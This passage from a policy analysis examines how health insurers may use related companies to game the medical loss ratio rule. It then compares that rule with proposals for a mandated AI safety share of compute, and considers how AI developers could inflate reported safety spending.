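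The study then tested whether Medicare Advantage plans spent more per customer when their insurer made more use of related companies. It adjusted for each plan's state, owner and size, and for how sick its customers appeared to be. When the related-company share was 10 percentage points higher, medical spending was $140 higher per customer per year, or 1.4 percent more. A second version, which adjusted the spending figures themselves for customers' health, produced an estimate of $105, which was not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

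Higher transfer prices could produce this result. Average spending was about $9,900 per customer, so 10 percent of it is $990. Prices alone would explain the extra $140 if related companies charged about 16 percent more than the market price. That markup is plausible, but the plans may also have paid for more services, or their customers may have been sicker in ways the data missed. Brookings describes its findings as clues and does not claim to show cause and effect.

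The $140 would raise an average plan's ratio by about 1.3 percentage points, enough to move a plan from 84 percent to just above the 85 percent minimum. But plans that sent more than 10 percent of their spending to related companies generally had lower ratios than other plans. If high transfer prices were the main difference between the two groups, the plans that sent more to related companies should have had higher ratios. Insurers could still have been evading the rule if those with low ratios had the most reason to use related companies.

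The Commonwealth Fund, which also supported McCue and Hall's work on the rule, paid for this study.

### What UnitedHealthcare pays Optum's doctors

A federal requirement that insurers publish their negotiated prices has since allowed a more direct comparison. *UnitedHealthcare Pays Optum Providers More Than Non-Optum Providers* (Arnold and Fulton, 2025) compared the prices UnitedHealthcare pays the two groups for patients with employer or individual coverage. It used 385,434 prices from 21,458 medical practices in 28 metropolitan areas, according to *Optum physicians are paid 17% more than peers* (Becker's ASC Review).

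Healthcare Dive reported that UnitedHealthcare paid Optum practices 62 percent more than rival insurers did, and paid other practices 38 percent more. If rivals paid both kinds of practice $100, UnitedHealthcare would pay Optum practices $162 and the others $138, so Optum practices would get 17 percent more.

The comparison with rival insurers accounts for any higher prices that Optum's practices charge everyone, perhaps because they are in expensive neighbourhoods. If UnitedHealthcare pays high prices to all practices, the comparison with practices outside Optum removes that difference too. The remaining 17 percent is specific to UnitedHealthcare's dealings with Optum.

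The gap rose to 61 percent in markets where UnitedHealthcare had at least a quarter of the customers. Arnold and Fulton had expected a larger gap there, because an insurer with less competition is more likely to fall below the minimum ratio.

The study's main weakness is its small number of relevant prices. UnitedHealthcare's payments to Optum made up less than 0.2 percent of the sample, or fewer than about 770 prices, and the 61 percent figure is based on only some of those. The study also covered a selection of common and expensive procedures, and Arnold and Fulton acknowledge that the results might not apply to other services. They call the study descriptive.

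The philanthropies Arnold Ventures and the Commonwealth Fund paid for the study. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that the funders had "known biases" and that the study "cherry-picks data and is flat-out wrong". It said that UnitedHealthcare pays Optum rates in line with those it pays other doctors, and could not offer competitive plans if it paid Optum 17 percent more.

The objection about the sample is stronger than the one about competition. An insurer that overpays an independent clinic loses the money and may have to charge higher premiums, but if it overpays a clinic with the same owner, that owner gets the money back and can leave premiums as they were. Competition would still limit the group's total profit, but it would not force the insurer to pay the group's clinics market prices.

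STAT had reached a similar result with a simpler comparison in 2024. It found that UnitedHealthcare paid 13 of 16 Optum practices more for common services than it paid other doctors in the same area. That comparison can't rule out that Optum's practices also charge other insurers more.

### Evidence that points the other way

A study in the September 2026 issue of *Health Affairs* found no sign that UnitedHealthcare overpaid its parent company's surgery centres. The parent, UnitedHealth, owns about 300 of these centres, which perform operations that don't require an overnight hospital stay. The study compared the fees that UnitedHealthcare and its three largest rivals had negotiated for 2023. Becker's ASC Review reports the averages in *UnitedHealthcare paid its own ASCs $1,625 less than other payers for procedures*.

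| Fee for the use of the centre | UnitedHealthcare | Rival insurers |
|---|---|---|
| Joint surgery (arthroscopy), UnitedHealth's centres | $4,401 | $5,840 |
| Joint surgery (arthroscopy), other centres | $5,463 | $7,149 |
| Colonoscopy, UnitedHealth's centres | $1,690 | $3,315 |
| Colonoscopy, other centres | $2,618 | $3,502 |

UnitedHealthcare paid less than its rivals everywhere, so the fair test is whether its discount was smaller at its own centres. For arthroscopy, the discount was about 25 percent at its own centres and 24 percent elsewhere. For colonoscopy, it was 49 percent at its own centres and 25 percent elsewhere. Under Arnold and Fulton's method, these averages give a relative price that is lower at its own centres than elsewhere, by about 1 percent for arthroscopy and 32 percent for colonoscopy.

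Low fees at its own centres reduce UnitedHealthcare's reported claims and make the minimum harder to reach. The two studies cover different services and years, so both could be right, but together they make it unlikely that UnitedHealth overpays all its medical businesses.

Results are also mixed when hospitals own the insurer. *Most hospitals with vertically integrated MA plans charge similar prices* (Mackleby et al., 2026) compared what hospitals charged their own Medicare Advantage plans with what they charged other plans for the same procedure. Prices for their own plans were 5.3 percent higher on average, although most hospitals charged similar prices to both. The gap was larger where fewer insurers competed, which fits Arnold and Fulton's finding about UnitedHealthcare's strongest markets.

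According to the Center for American Progress, the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, found in 2023 that plans with their own pharmacies consistently paid more at them than at independent ones. Mail-order and specialty pharmacies may be where an insurer can most easily add a markup that counts toward the ratio, since the vendor rule excludes what a pharmacy benefit manager adds to an independent pharmacy's price.

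### Payments without a price

All these comparisons depend on a price for each service, which capitation does not have. Payments not tied to specific claims rose significantly in several states in 2023, particularly in Medicare Advantage, according to a Fierce Healthcare article on an analysis by consultants at Bailit Health. Health officials usually welcome such payments, because a doctor whose pay doesn't depend on the number of tests gains nothing by ordering unnecessary ones.

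The consultants illustrate the risk with a hypothetical clinic that charges an outside insurer $300 for a treatment and charges the insurer that owns it $500. An examiner who saw both bills would notice the extra $200. If the insurer instead paid the clinic one amount for a patient's whole year of care, the examiner would have to work out whether that amount was too high for the patient's needs. The rise in these payments is not evidence that insurers have inflated them.

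Milliman's *Medical loss ratio requirements* (2026) also uses a theoretical example to show how related companies can earn profits that the insurer's ratio leaves out. PhRMA, the drug makers' trade association, commissioned the paper. PhRMA's members bargain with pharmacy benefit managers that insurers own, and they benefit when politicians blame those managers for high drug costs. The arithmetic is sound despite PhRMA's interest in the result, but a theoretical example can't show how often insurers earn profits this way.

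### Other reasons to own clinics

An insurer might buy clinics even without a minimum ratio. If an independent clinic and an insurer each add a markup, customers pay both. A single owner may earn more by charging less and attracting more customers. Common ownership can also help doctors and the insurer share information and avoid waste.

Grasley and Guido (2025), in *Aligning Incentives or Gaming the System?*, found evidence of some savings when an insurer bought a large primary care practice in Denver in 2017. The practice continued to see patients from other insurers, so the study could use claims from 2015 to 2019 to compare the insurer's patients with the others before and after the purchase.

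Doctors at the practice became more likely to send the new owner's commercial customers to cheaper specialists. This saved about $300 for each referral to hospital care, or 18 percent of the average cost. Such savings reduce claims, so they lower the insurer's ratio and could make the insurer owe a rebate.

In Medicare Advantage, the purchase mainly increased the insurer's revenue. The government pays these plans more for patients with more recorded illnesses. After the purchase, doctors recorded more diagnoses for the owner's Medicare patients, which raised payments to the insurer by an estimated $998 to $1,805 per patient per year, or about 30 percent. Diagnostic procedures such as blood tests rose about five times as much as treatment, so the patients were probably not much sicker. The researchers could not tell whether the doctors were now recording too many illnesses or had previously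 missed some. Stanford University programmes funded the work.

Revenue from new diagnoses gives insurers a strong reason to buy medical practices, apart from transfer prices, but it can also create a need to raise those prices. Suppose a Medicare plan spends $86 million of its $100 million in revenue on care. If new diagnoses bring in another $5 million and its spending stays the same, its ratio falls from 86 to about 82 percent. The plan then has to return money to the government unless it spends more on care or pays its own clinics more.

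An insurer's owner can also profit from high prices at related clinics without affecting the ratio. If the insurer processes claims for a self-insured plan and pays its own clinics more, the employer bears the cost and the insurer's owner keeps the profit. Arnold and Fulton suggest that putting rival medical practices at a disadvantage is another motive.

### Did insurers mean to avoid rebates?

The bonus contracts that depended on an insurer's own ratio are still the best evidence of intent, because avoiding a rebate is the only obvious reason to write such a contract. High prices at related clinics are harder to interpret, because insurers could have several motives for paying them.

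A better test would check whether transfer prices rise when an insurer is about to miss its minimum ratio. Neither Brookings nor Arnold and Fulton could run this test. Arnold and Fulton's result for markets where UnitedHealthcare has a large share comes closest, but a large share also gives a company more power to overcharge employers and weaken rival practices, which could also explain the result.

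Many insurers also have ratios high enough to make the tactic unnecessary. The average in Brookings' Medicare Advantage sample was about 89 percent. If a plan with that ratio sent 17 percent of its claims to related companies at 15 percent above market prices, its ratio at market prices would be about 87 percent, still above the 85 percent minimum.

CMS also suspended several UnitedHealthcare contracts in Medicare Advantage, which is evidence against the claim that the company can set its ratio as it likes. If the group could freely move money to Optum, it had good reason to do so before the suspensions. However, those contracts were small, and Optum may have provided little of the care they covered.

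Healthcare Dive reported in November 2025 that the Department of Justice has been investigating whether UnitedHealth profits improperly from its control of so much of the industry, including through the relationship between UnitedHealthcare and Optum. Unlike researchers, investigators can demand the internal documents that would show how the company sets its prices.

### Proposed reforms

The most modest proposal is disclosure. Brookings' *Related businesses and preservation of Medicare’s Medical Loss Ratio rules*, which the Commonwealth Fund also supported, recommends that CMS require owners of Medicare Advantage plans to name every related supplier and report its transfer prices. The Center for American Progress would also have owners show how those prices compare with what they pay other providers, and it considers such proposals relevant to other insurance markets. Disclosure would let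 researchers and regulators measure the problem, but would not by itself change any insurer's ratio.

Both organisations also want a market-price test, under which an insurer could count a payment to a related company only up to a benchmark. In the worked example, the insurer could count $40 million of the $46 million it paid its clinics. Its ratio would return to 74 percent, and customers would get their $6 million.

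Tax authorities already use such a test. A multinational company can reduce its taxes by having a subsidiary in a low-tax country charge high prices to one in a high-tax country. The authorities therefore ask what price two unrelated companies would have agreed on, which they call the arm's-length price. Often no unrelated companies trade exactly the same thing, so the company and the authorities argue over which trade is the closest match.

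The test is easiest to apply in Medicare Advantage. Its plans usually pay doctors and hospitals about the same as the government's own Medicare programme, which publishes its fees. If a plan paid its own doctor $250 for a service with a Medicare fee of $100, it could count only $100 toward the ratio.

Commercial prices vary much more, so the choice of benchmark could decide the outcome. In Arnold and Fulton's figures, UnitedHealthcare pays Optum $162 for a service that costs its rivals $100. UnitedHealthcare would lose credit for $62 if regulators used the rivals' price, but only $24 if they used the $138 it pays independent practices. The Center for American Progress suggests a multiple of Medicare's fees, which would be simpler. But if the limit were 150 percent of Medicare's fee, a related clinic that charged 120 percent could raise its price to the limit, and the insurer could still count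 the full payment.

Under capitation, regulators would need a benchmark for each patient, adjusted for how sick the patient is. They would have to rely on diagnoses that the group's own doctors record. The Denver practice recorded many more diagnoses after an insurer bought it, so a group could raise its benchmark along with its payments.

PBMs have no public list of fees to use as a benchmark. Brookings proposes that CMS agree on a pricing method with each company in advance, as tax authorities sometimes do with multinationals. Milliman discusses a benchmark based on usual and customary charges.

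Regulators could also calculate one ratio for the whole group, counting what its clinics spend on care instead of what they charge, so that the transfer price doesn't affect the result. Suppose the clinics in the example spend $36 million to provide care worth $40 million at market prices. The group then spends $34 million on outside care and $36 million at its own clinics, so its ratio is 70 percent and it owes $10 million.

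This would be stricter than a market-price test, because it would exclude the clinics' ordinary $4 million profit as well as the $6 million markup. An insurer that bought the same care from independent clinics could count that ordinary profit, so the rule would penalise ownership even when prices were fair. Clinics that also treat other insurers' customers would have to divide their costs between the two groups, and they could assign too much to the insurer that owns them. The clinics could also let their spending rise, since it would count towards the ratio.

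The most drastic option is to ban insurers from owning medical businesses. Supporters compare this with the Glass-Steagall Act, which separated commercial from investment banking. Arkansas passed a law barring PBMs from owning pharmacies, which opponents have challenged in court. A national ban on insurers owning medical businesses would remove transfer prices, but it would also end any savings like those in Denver and could force Kaiser to break up.

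A ban might not stop other kinds of gaming. Grasley and Guido found that after the insurer began paying independent practices a fixed amount per patient, they recorded about as many extra diagnoses as the acquired practice. A contract can therefore give doctors some of the same incentives as ownership, but it can't return a clinic's profits to the insurer unless the clinic agrees to share them.

HHS or CMS asked for comments on vertical integration in 2022 and 2024. CMS asked again in its proposed Medicare Advantage rule for 2026, this time about changing how the ratio is calculated. According to the Center for American Progress, HHS had still taken no significant steps to address the problem, and extending most of the proposals beyond Medicare would probably require a new law. AIR (2026), a set of policy options on fraud and waste in Medicare Advantage, lists inflated payments to related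 companies among the ways a plan could game its ratio.

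## How closely would a mandated AI safety share resemble this rule?

Like the 80/20 rule, a mandated safety share would set a legal minimum for the fraction of a company's resources that goes to an approved purpose. Most of the details would differ, including some that make the insurance rule enforceable. No bill appears to contain such a minimum for AI developers yet, so the comparison relies on appeals by scientists, a pledge that OpenAI reportedly broke and a few outline proposals.

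### Appeals and a pledge

The best-known appeal comes from Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in 2024. They called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least one third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. The money would cover nine areas of research, including how models work internally, how to test them for dangerous abilities and how to reduce bias. The authors, who included three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, released the first version a week before an international summit on AI safety, according to Insurance Journal (2023).

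The paper describes one third as comparable to funding for AI capabilities but gives no calculation for the figure. Congress did not base the insurance minimums on an estimate of insurers' needs either.

Bengio and colleagues say regulators should require measures such as incident reporting and access for outside auditors, but they do not ask governments to enforce the one-third share.

Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, made a similar appeal in 2023. Their joint statement asked leading developers for "a minimum spending commitment of one third of their AI R&D" and asked governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion. The two appeals are not independent, because the organisers' announcement, Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and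 the West Propose Joint Strategy*, quotes four participants who also co-wrote the *Science* paper. A summary of the group's 2024 statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, mentions emergency preparedness and independent audits but no spending share.

In July 2023, OpenAI went further than an appeal and pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI much smarter than people, over four years, as Gan recounts in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team responsible. Fortune (2024) cited half a dozen sources who said that the team never came close to receiving 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips.

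The pledge was also vague. According to Quartz, one person told Fortune that OpenAI had never made clear whether it meant 20 percent a year for four years or 5 percent a year. OpenAI later described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety, without mentioning that team. The pledge was also based on the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, so it would have become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, 20 percent of the original amount would be 5 percent of the total two years later.

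### Proposals for a legal minimum

The most detailed proposal for a mandate is *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. The government would require leading developers to use at least a quarter or so of their computing power for safety research and about 70 percent to serve outside customers, which would leave 5 percent for making models more capable. The group spent about a week on its proposals and calls them tentative.

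Developers would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with limited exceptions. A developer that used the allocation to improve its models would therefore be sharing the improvements with its competitors, which is meant to spare auditors from deciding what counts as safety. The AI Futures Project would start with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if developers spent it all on capabilities, and raise it once the system worked.

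The group would prefer a legal limit on the risk each company creates, as judged by independent assessors, to a fixed share. But it thinks such a limit would take longer to prepare and be easier for a government to abuse.

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a forum post by ptd (2026), calls for companies to commit to this share themselves or for governments to press them to. ECI, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many tests of AI models into one score. The post gives a score of 169 for GPT-6 Astra, so the commitment would apply only to considerably stronger models. The post bases the 25 percent on estimates that safety accounts for 20 to 30 percent of the capital cost of nuclear plants.

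Lawmakers have taken other approaches. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* describes a draft duty of care that US senators were debating in September 2026. Under the draft, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Representative Ro Khanna was planning a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, Stan reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026).

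The bill closest to a safety share is California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on December 7, 2026. Leading developers would have to publish monthly reports on how much computing power they use for safety and how much for advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the figures. The bill would also cap the share of computing power that developers can devote to AI that builds more capable successors, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), but the article mentions no minimum share for safety.

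As reported, the California bill has a counterpart to the ACA's reporting requirement but not to its minimum ratio.

### The two rules part by part

Neither Bengio and colleagues nor the AI Futures Project mentions the medical loss ratio, so the comparison below is an inference from their proposals and the insurance regulations.

| | Insurers' 80/20 rule | Call by Bengio and colleagues | Minimum proposed by the AI Futures Project |
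|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Federal law | Appeal | Proposed law |
| Numerator | Claims and quality improvement | Research on safety and ethical use | Published safety research, or computing power given to safety non-profits |
| Denominator | Premiums after taxes and fees | AI research budget | All computing power |
| Minimum | 80 or 85% | One third | About 5% at first, later perhaps 25% |
| Unit | Dollars, over three years | Money, no period stated | Computing power, no period stated |
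| Reporting standard | National definitions and yearly reports | None | Publication, with auditors inside the company |
| Who receives a shortfall | Customers | Not stated | Not stated |
| Sanction | Rebates, and fines for failing to report or pay | None | Not specified |

The AI proposals leave some details unspecified, which is unsurprising, since the ACA itself left the NAIC and HHS to define quality improvement. But a minimum's effect depends largely on which denominator it uses and what happens when a company falls short, so two laws that both required "25 percent for safety" could have very different effects.

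### Work without an invoice

An insurer's claims are mostly bills from outside doctors, hospitals and pharmacies. Each bill lists a patient, a treatment and a price, and an examiner can check it against the provider's records. The patient also knows whether the treatment took place.

Most AI safety work happens inside the company that would have to meet the minimum. Its staff test a model or study why it misbehaves, using the company's own chips, so no outside party bills the company for the work. Many of the people who benefit have never used the product and could not tell whether the company did the work.

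The closest insurance equivalent to a developer's internal safety work is quality improvement, which insurers often carry out with their own staff. Spending on quality improvement is only about 1 percent of premiums, so exaggerating it barely changes the ratio. In a safety share, internal work would make up nearly the whole numerator. The 41.5 percent exaggeration that HHS assumed for quality improvement would let a developer that used 17.7 percent of its computing power for safety report 25 percent.

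Computer records can replace some of the missing invoices. Gan cites research showing that computing power is easy to measure and that cloud companies can see whether a job trains a model or answers customers' questions. It is harder to tell whether an experiment is meant to make a model safer or more capable. The AI Futures Project expects most research to do some of both.

Developers could also buy safety work from outsiders or, under the AI Futures Project's plan, give computing power to non-profits. An auditor could verify these transfers much as CMS verifies a payment to an independent hospital. But outside researchers might not be able to study a developer's newest models unless the developer also gave them access.

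An AI regulator would have a practical advantage over CMS in overseeing far fewer companies. Becker said that the California bill would apply to the five fastest-moving developers. CMS examined only about 50 insurers' reports in its first five years of examinations, but a regulator with five companies could keep auditors at all of them.

### A share of what?

The 80/20 rule limits an insurer's markup because its denominator is premiums, the prices customers pay. A share of research spending doesn't depend on prices, so a developer could double what it charges customers without changing its safety share.

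The denominator also affects how a company can comply. Suppose a developer spends $900 million a year on making its models more capable and $100 million on safety, so its safety share is 10 percent. It could reach one third in any of these ways:

| | Capability research ($ million) | Safety research ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Add safety research | 900 | 450 | 1,350 |
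| Move money within the same budget | 667 | 333 | 1,000 |
| Cut capability research only | 200 | 100 | 300 |

The case in the last row resembles an insurer that meets its minimum by cutting premiums instead of spending more on care. Lower premiums save customers money. The equivalent in AI would slow the development of more powerful systems, which is the AI Futures Project's main goal, but it would pay for no additional safety research. It would therefore not satisfy someone who supports the minimum because the field needs more researchers.

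A developer at the one-third minimum could spend another $2 on capabilities for every extra $1 it spent on safety. This is the closest parallel to how the 80/20 rule lets an insurer keep another 25 cents for each extra dollar it pays in claims. But the insurer can take its 25 cents as profit, while the developer would only be allowed to spend more of its own money.

A share of revenue would resemble the insurance rule more closely but fit AI developers poorly, because investors pay for much of their work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, used press reports to estimate that Anthropic would have $4.5 billion in revenue and $9.7 billion in expenses in 2025. A quarter of its revenue would be about $1.1 billion, and a quarter of its expenses about $2.4 billion. A revenue rule would not require a developer with a powerful model but no customers to spend anything on safety.

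Measuring computing power instead of money changes the result again. Anthropic has pointed out that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a leading model, so safety's share of computing power doesn't show a company's overall effort (reported in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Suppose a company has a research budget of $700 million for computing and $300 million for staff, and safety receives 6 percent of the computing and 20 percent of the staff. Safety then receives about 10 percent of the total budget. If the required minimum were above 6 percent of computing power, the company would have to run more or larger safety experiments, even if it thought hiring more researchers would be more useful.

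### Who would pay?

An insurer that raises its ratio without charging more has to take the money from overhead and profit, while a developer that raises its safety share with a fixed supply of chips has to take computing power from its customers or its capability research.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this choice. If the computing power is taken from serving customers, new capabilities arrive on schedule but customers get less service in the meantime. If it is taken from capability research, researchers have more time to make each new model safe, but customers wait longer for better models. Which option is less harmful to customers depends mainly on how much of the computing power freed at the end of the development period could be used to serve them. Gan's numbers come from an assumed scenario, so they can't show how much a given share would improve safety.

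In either case, customers would lose something in the short run, whereas the ACA's supporters expected the 80/20 rule to give customers better value. Anthropic has said that demand for its computing power has historically exceeded supply. If a minimum safety share of computing power took capacity away from customers, it could therefore lead to higher prices or stricter usage limits, and nothing in the requirement would prevent that.

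### When higher spending is the goal

Medical care is valuable, but Congress also wanted it to cost less, so the rise in claims that Cicala and colleagues found was disappointing. A similar rise in AI safety spending would be encouraging, because the purpose of a safety share is to increase that spending.

This removes one of the main objections to the insurance rule, that it weakens the incentive to hold down claims. But spending is still only a means to safety, and a safety budget, like an insurer's claims, can grow just because prices rise. If several developers had to expand their safety teams at once, they might bid up the salaries of a limited number of experienced researchers.

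Additional research may also achieve less than the first projects did. Gan assumes that doubling safety's share of computing power from 5 to 10 percent would speed up learning about safety by only about a fifth. That assumption may be wrong, but the doubling would count the same under a spending rule whatever it produced.

A safety share would probably also require a much larger change than the 80/20 rule did. In 2011, insurers' average ratio exceeded the minimum in every market. Anthropic estimated that safety used about 6 percent of its AI research computing in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). To raise that share to one third without cutting other research, Anthropic would need nearly eight times as much computing power for safety. The gap in money may be smaller, since Bengio and colleagues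 call for a share of budgets, which include salaries.

### No agreed accounts

Insurers were already filing standard accounts with state regulators before 2011, and Senator Rockefeller's staff used those accounts to calculate medical loss ratios. The NAIC still had to define quality improvement, but claims and premiums were established categories.

AI developers have no such category for safety. Epoch AI divides company spending into research computing, other computing, staff and everything else. It could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from the rest. Anthropic's 6 percent figure relies on approximate labels for a single week of computing. The company told investors that it plans its computing power "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", which suggests it does not keep the records an audit would need.

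Because so little financial data is available, *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* examined the research that companies publish. It found a clear fall in safety's share of Anthropic's publications, but acknowledges that the company may only have begun to publish more about its products. Published research is also a poor measure of cost.

Developers and regulators would also have to agree on what counts as safety. Bengio and colleagues include work on bias and on defences against misuse, while the AI Futures Project focuses on human extinction and permanent loss of control. Testing whether a chatbot treats job applicants unfairly would clearly qualify under the first approach but might not under the second.

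Some of this work has begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes the allocation of computing power as a public measure and says that independent evaluators will monitor it at Anthropic. If California's bill passes, evaluators there will need a definition of safety work that they can apply every month. The NAIC wrote its definitions in a few months, but it had already overseen insurers' accounts for years.

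### After a shortfall

An insurer's rebate goes to the people who overpaid, or at least to people in a similar position. An AI developer that neglects safety also puts people who aren't its customers at risk, so a refund to customers would compensate few of those affected. A law could instead send the money to outside safety researchers, which would at least pay for some of the work the developer neglected.

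Delay matters more for AI safety research than for insurance rebates. An insurer can pay its rebate up to nine months after the year ends, and customers lose little by waiting. But safety research that a developer should have done before releasing a model may be useless once the model has caused harm. In Gan's model, early safety research is especially valuable because it reduces all later risk.

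The insurance rule's three-year average would be particularly unsuitable. Anthropic's spending on computing quadrupled in the year to mid-2026. If a developer's computing power grew at that rate, it would have 1 unit in the first year, 4 in the second and 16 in the third. If the law required 25 percent of the three-year total to go to safety, the developer could do no safety research in the first year and still comply by using 26.25 percent of its computing power for safety in the other two.

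If the only penalty resembled a rebate, a rich developer could choose to pay it instead of meeting the safety minimum. Medicare Advantage has a stricter penalty, since CMS stops a plan from enrolling new customers after three years below the minimum. The equivalent for AI might be a ban on releasing or training new models, but it would have to take effect much sooner. In the AI Futures Project's example, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating programming to outperforming the best human experts at almost everything.

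## How might AI developers game a mandated safety share?

Developers would probably find it easiest to relabel existing work as safety spending. Training a model to behave well, testing it and guarding it against theft all serve the product as well as safety, and together they could cost far more than the research that everyone accepts as safety work. Developers could also copy other methods that insurers have used or may have used, though the insurance evidence is much better for some than for others.

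No developer has faced a legal minimum yet, so the examples here use an invented one. Its research budget is $10 billion a year. Computing takes $7 billion of that, and staff and everything else take $3 billion. Divided by purpose, the budget looks like this:

| Part of the research budget | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Undisputed safety research | 0.5 |
| Post-training | 2.4 |
| Testing | 0.8 |
| Security | 0.6 |
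| Other research, mainly on more capable models | 5.7 |
| Total | 10.0 |

A law requires the developer to spend a third of its budget, $3.33 billion, on safety, so it has to report about $2.8 billion more in safety spending. It could comply honestly by moving that amount from other research. It could also keep its other research and add $4.25 billion of safety work, because the added spending would also raise the budget, and with it the required amount.

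### Relabelling work that serves two purposes

In post-training, a developer takes a model that has learned from a huge body of text and trains it further to follow instructions and behave well. The same training run can teach it both to write better code and to refuse to help build a weapon. Testing finds both dangerous abilities and mistakes that would annoy customers. Security stops criminals from stealing and misusing a model, and also protects the developer's most valuable asset.

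The developer spends $3.8 billion on these three activities. If it counts three quarters of that as safety, it reports $3.35 billion and complies without changing anything it does. It would not have to make up any work, and its staff could defend many of the entries in good faith.

AI developers could stretch the definition of safety spending, much as insurers stretched their quality improvement category. Federal examiners found marketing, lobbying and head-office costs in that category. OpenAI set a small precedent in AI when it later described its computing pledge more broadly.

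Developers would therefore probably stretch a safety category, but we can't estimate from insurance how far they would go. HHS assumed an exaggeration of 41.5 percent for insurers, while the hypothetical developer would report nearly seven times its undisputed safety spending.

### Why relabelling could matter more than it did in insurance

Suppose examiners wrongly accept a tenth of the spending they must judge by its purpose. An insurer that reports 1 percent of premiums as quality improvement would gain 0.1 percentage points. A developer that reports a third of a $10 billion budget as safety spending would gain about 3.3 points, or $333 million, because examiners would have to judge nearly all of that spending by its purpose.

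AI developers' work is also harder to classify than insurers'. HHS could exclude advertising and wall art by name because neither improves anyone's health. A list of exclusions would help less with post-training, because it does make models safer. Even undisputed safety research can make models more capable, for example by showing how to get them to follow complicated instructions. In one projection, the AI Futures Project assumes that five units of computing power used for safety research advance capabilities as much as one unit used for capability research.

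More auditing would reduce the error but might not make it small. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how companies could report their use of computing power and how auditors could check those reports. They argue that their basic method would not withstand companies that tried to cheat, but that further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the developer's research computing, the error could be as much as $420 million, which is more than the roughly $300 million of computing in its undisputed safety research.

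The contrast with insurance has limits. Some insurers included improper bonuses even in the claims category, and an AI regulator would have far fewer companies to watch.

### Choosing expensive methods

A developer could also reach the minimum by doing the same safety work at a higher cost. Suppose it spends $100 million a year testing whether its models deceive users, using 10,000 simulated conversations for each model. Running 100,000 instead would add $900 million to its safety spending.

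If a model deceives users in about half of conversations, the larger test narrows the margin of error from 1 percentage point to about 0.3, and few decisions would depend on the difference. But if the model misbehaves only once in 50,000 conversations, the smaller test has an 18 percent chance of catching it, compared with 86 percent for the larger one. An auditor would struggle to tell which test was wasteful, just as CMS can't tell from a hospital bill whether the insurer tried to negotiate a lower price.

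Padding is less attractive to a developer than relabelling because the developer has to spend the money. But padding by buying more computing time is quicker than finding good researchers and useful projects for them.

A developer that spends only the required minimum on safety gains little from making its safety work more efficient. If its staff found a way to run a $1 billion safety test for $400 million, it would have to spend the remaining $600 million on something else that counted as safety. This could still improve safety if the money went to useful research. An insurer below its minimum medical loss ratio is in a similar position.

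The insurance evidence for padding is suggestive. Cicala and colleagues found that claims rose by about 7 percent at insurers with low medical loss ratios, but they could not separate weaker cost control from better coverage. Those insurers could also hope to recover the extra cost through premiums, whereas a developer's investors would bear much of it and so have a reason to object. A mandated safety share would probably still weaken developers' incentive to control costs, but we can't infer much about how much they would waste from the size of the effect in insurance.

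### Putting a value on computing time

The developer's undisputed safety research includes $300 million of computing, or 150 million hours of chip time at a cost of $2 an hour. If the developer valued those hours at a public rental price of $6, they would appear to cost $900 million. That would close $600 million of the gap without giving the safety researchers any more computing.

The trick works only if the developer prices the chips used for safety differently from the rest. If it priced all its research computing at $6 an hour, its total budget would appear to be $24 billion, including $1.1 billion for safety, and the safety share would fall from 5 percent to 4.6 percent.

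A minimum share of computing power would not depend on prices, but it would require other estimates. An hour on an old chip does less work than an hour on a new one, so a developer that ran its safety research on old chips and counted those hours as equal to hours on new ones would overstate safety's share. To prevent this, Dean and Larsen would convert all chips to a common unit and publish the conversion ratios.

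A developer could also count idle chips as safety spending. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company report, 7 percent of the computing power is idle because of spare machines, breakdowns and new equipment that is not yet running. At that rate, the hypothetical developer has $490 million of idle computing. It could reserve those machines for its safety team on paper and count the whole amount.

In a financial filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that serves research, customers and internal use. Under a mandated safety share, a company that uses the same chips for all these purposes would have to decide how much of their cost to assign to safety.

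The insurance evidence for this method is among the strongest. Two research teams found that insurers at risk of owing rebates tended to overestimate unpaid claims, which reduced rebates by roughly 10 to 17 percent. Some developers near a legal minimum would probably choose favourable estimates too. The researchers could detect the overestimates only because the actual bills arrived later, but no later bill would show that a developer had overvalued its own chips.

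### Buying from related suppliers

A developer could overpay for safety work if the money came back to it or its owner. Google, for example, owns both an AI developer and a cloud business that rents out computing power. If the invented developer belonged to such a group and paid its sister company 17 percent above the market price for $1 billion worth of safety computing, it could report an extra $170 million in safety spending. The 17 percent is the premium that Arnold and Fulton found UnitedHealthcare paying to its sister company's doctors.

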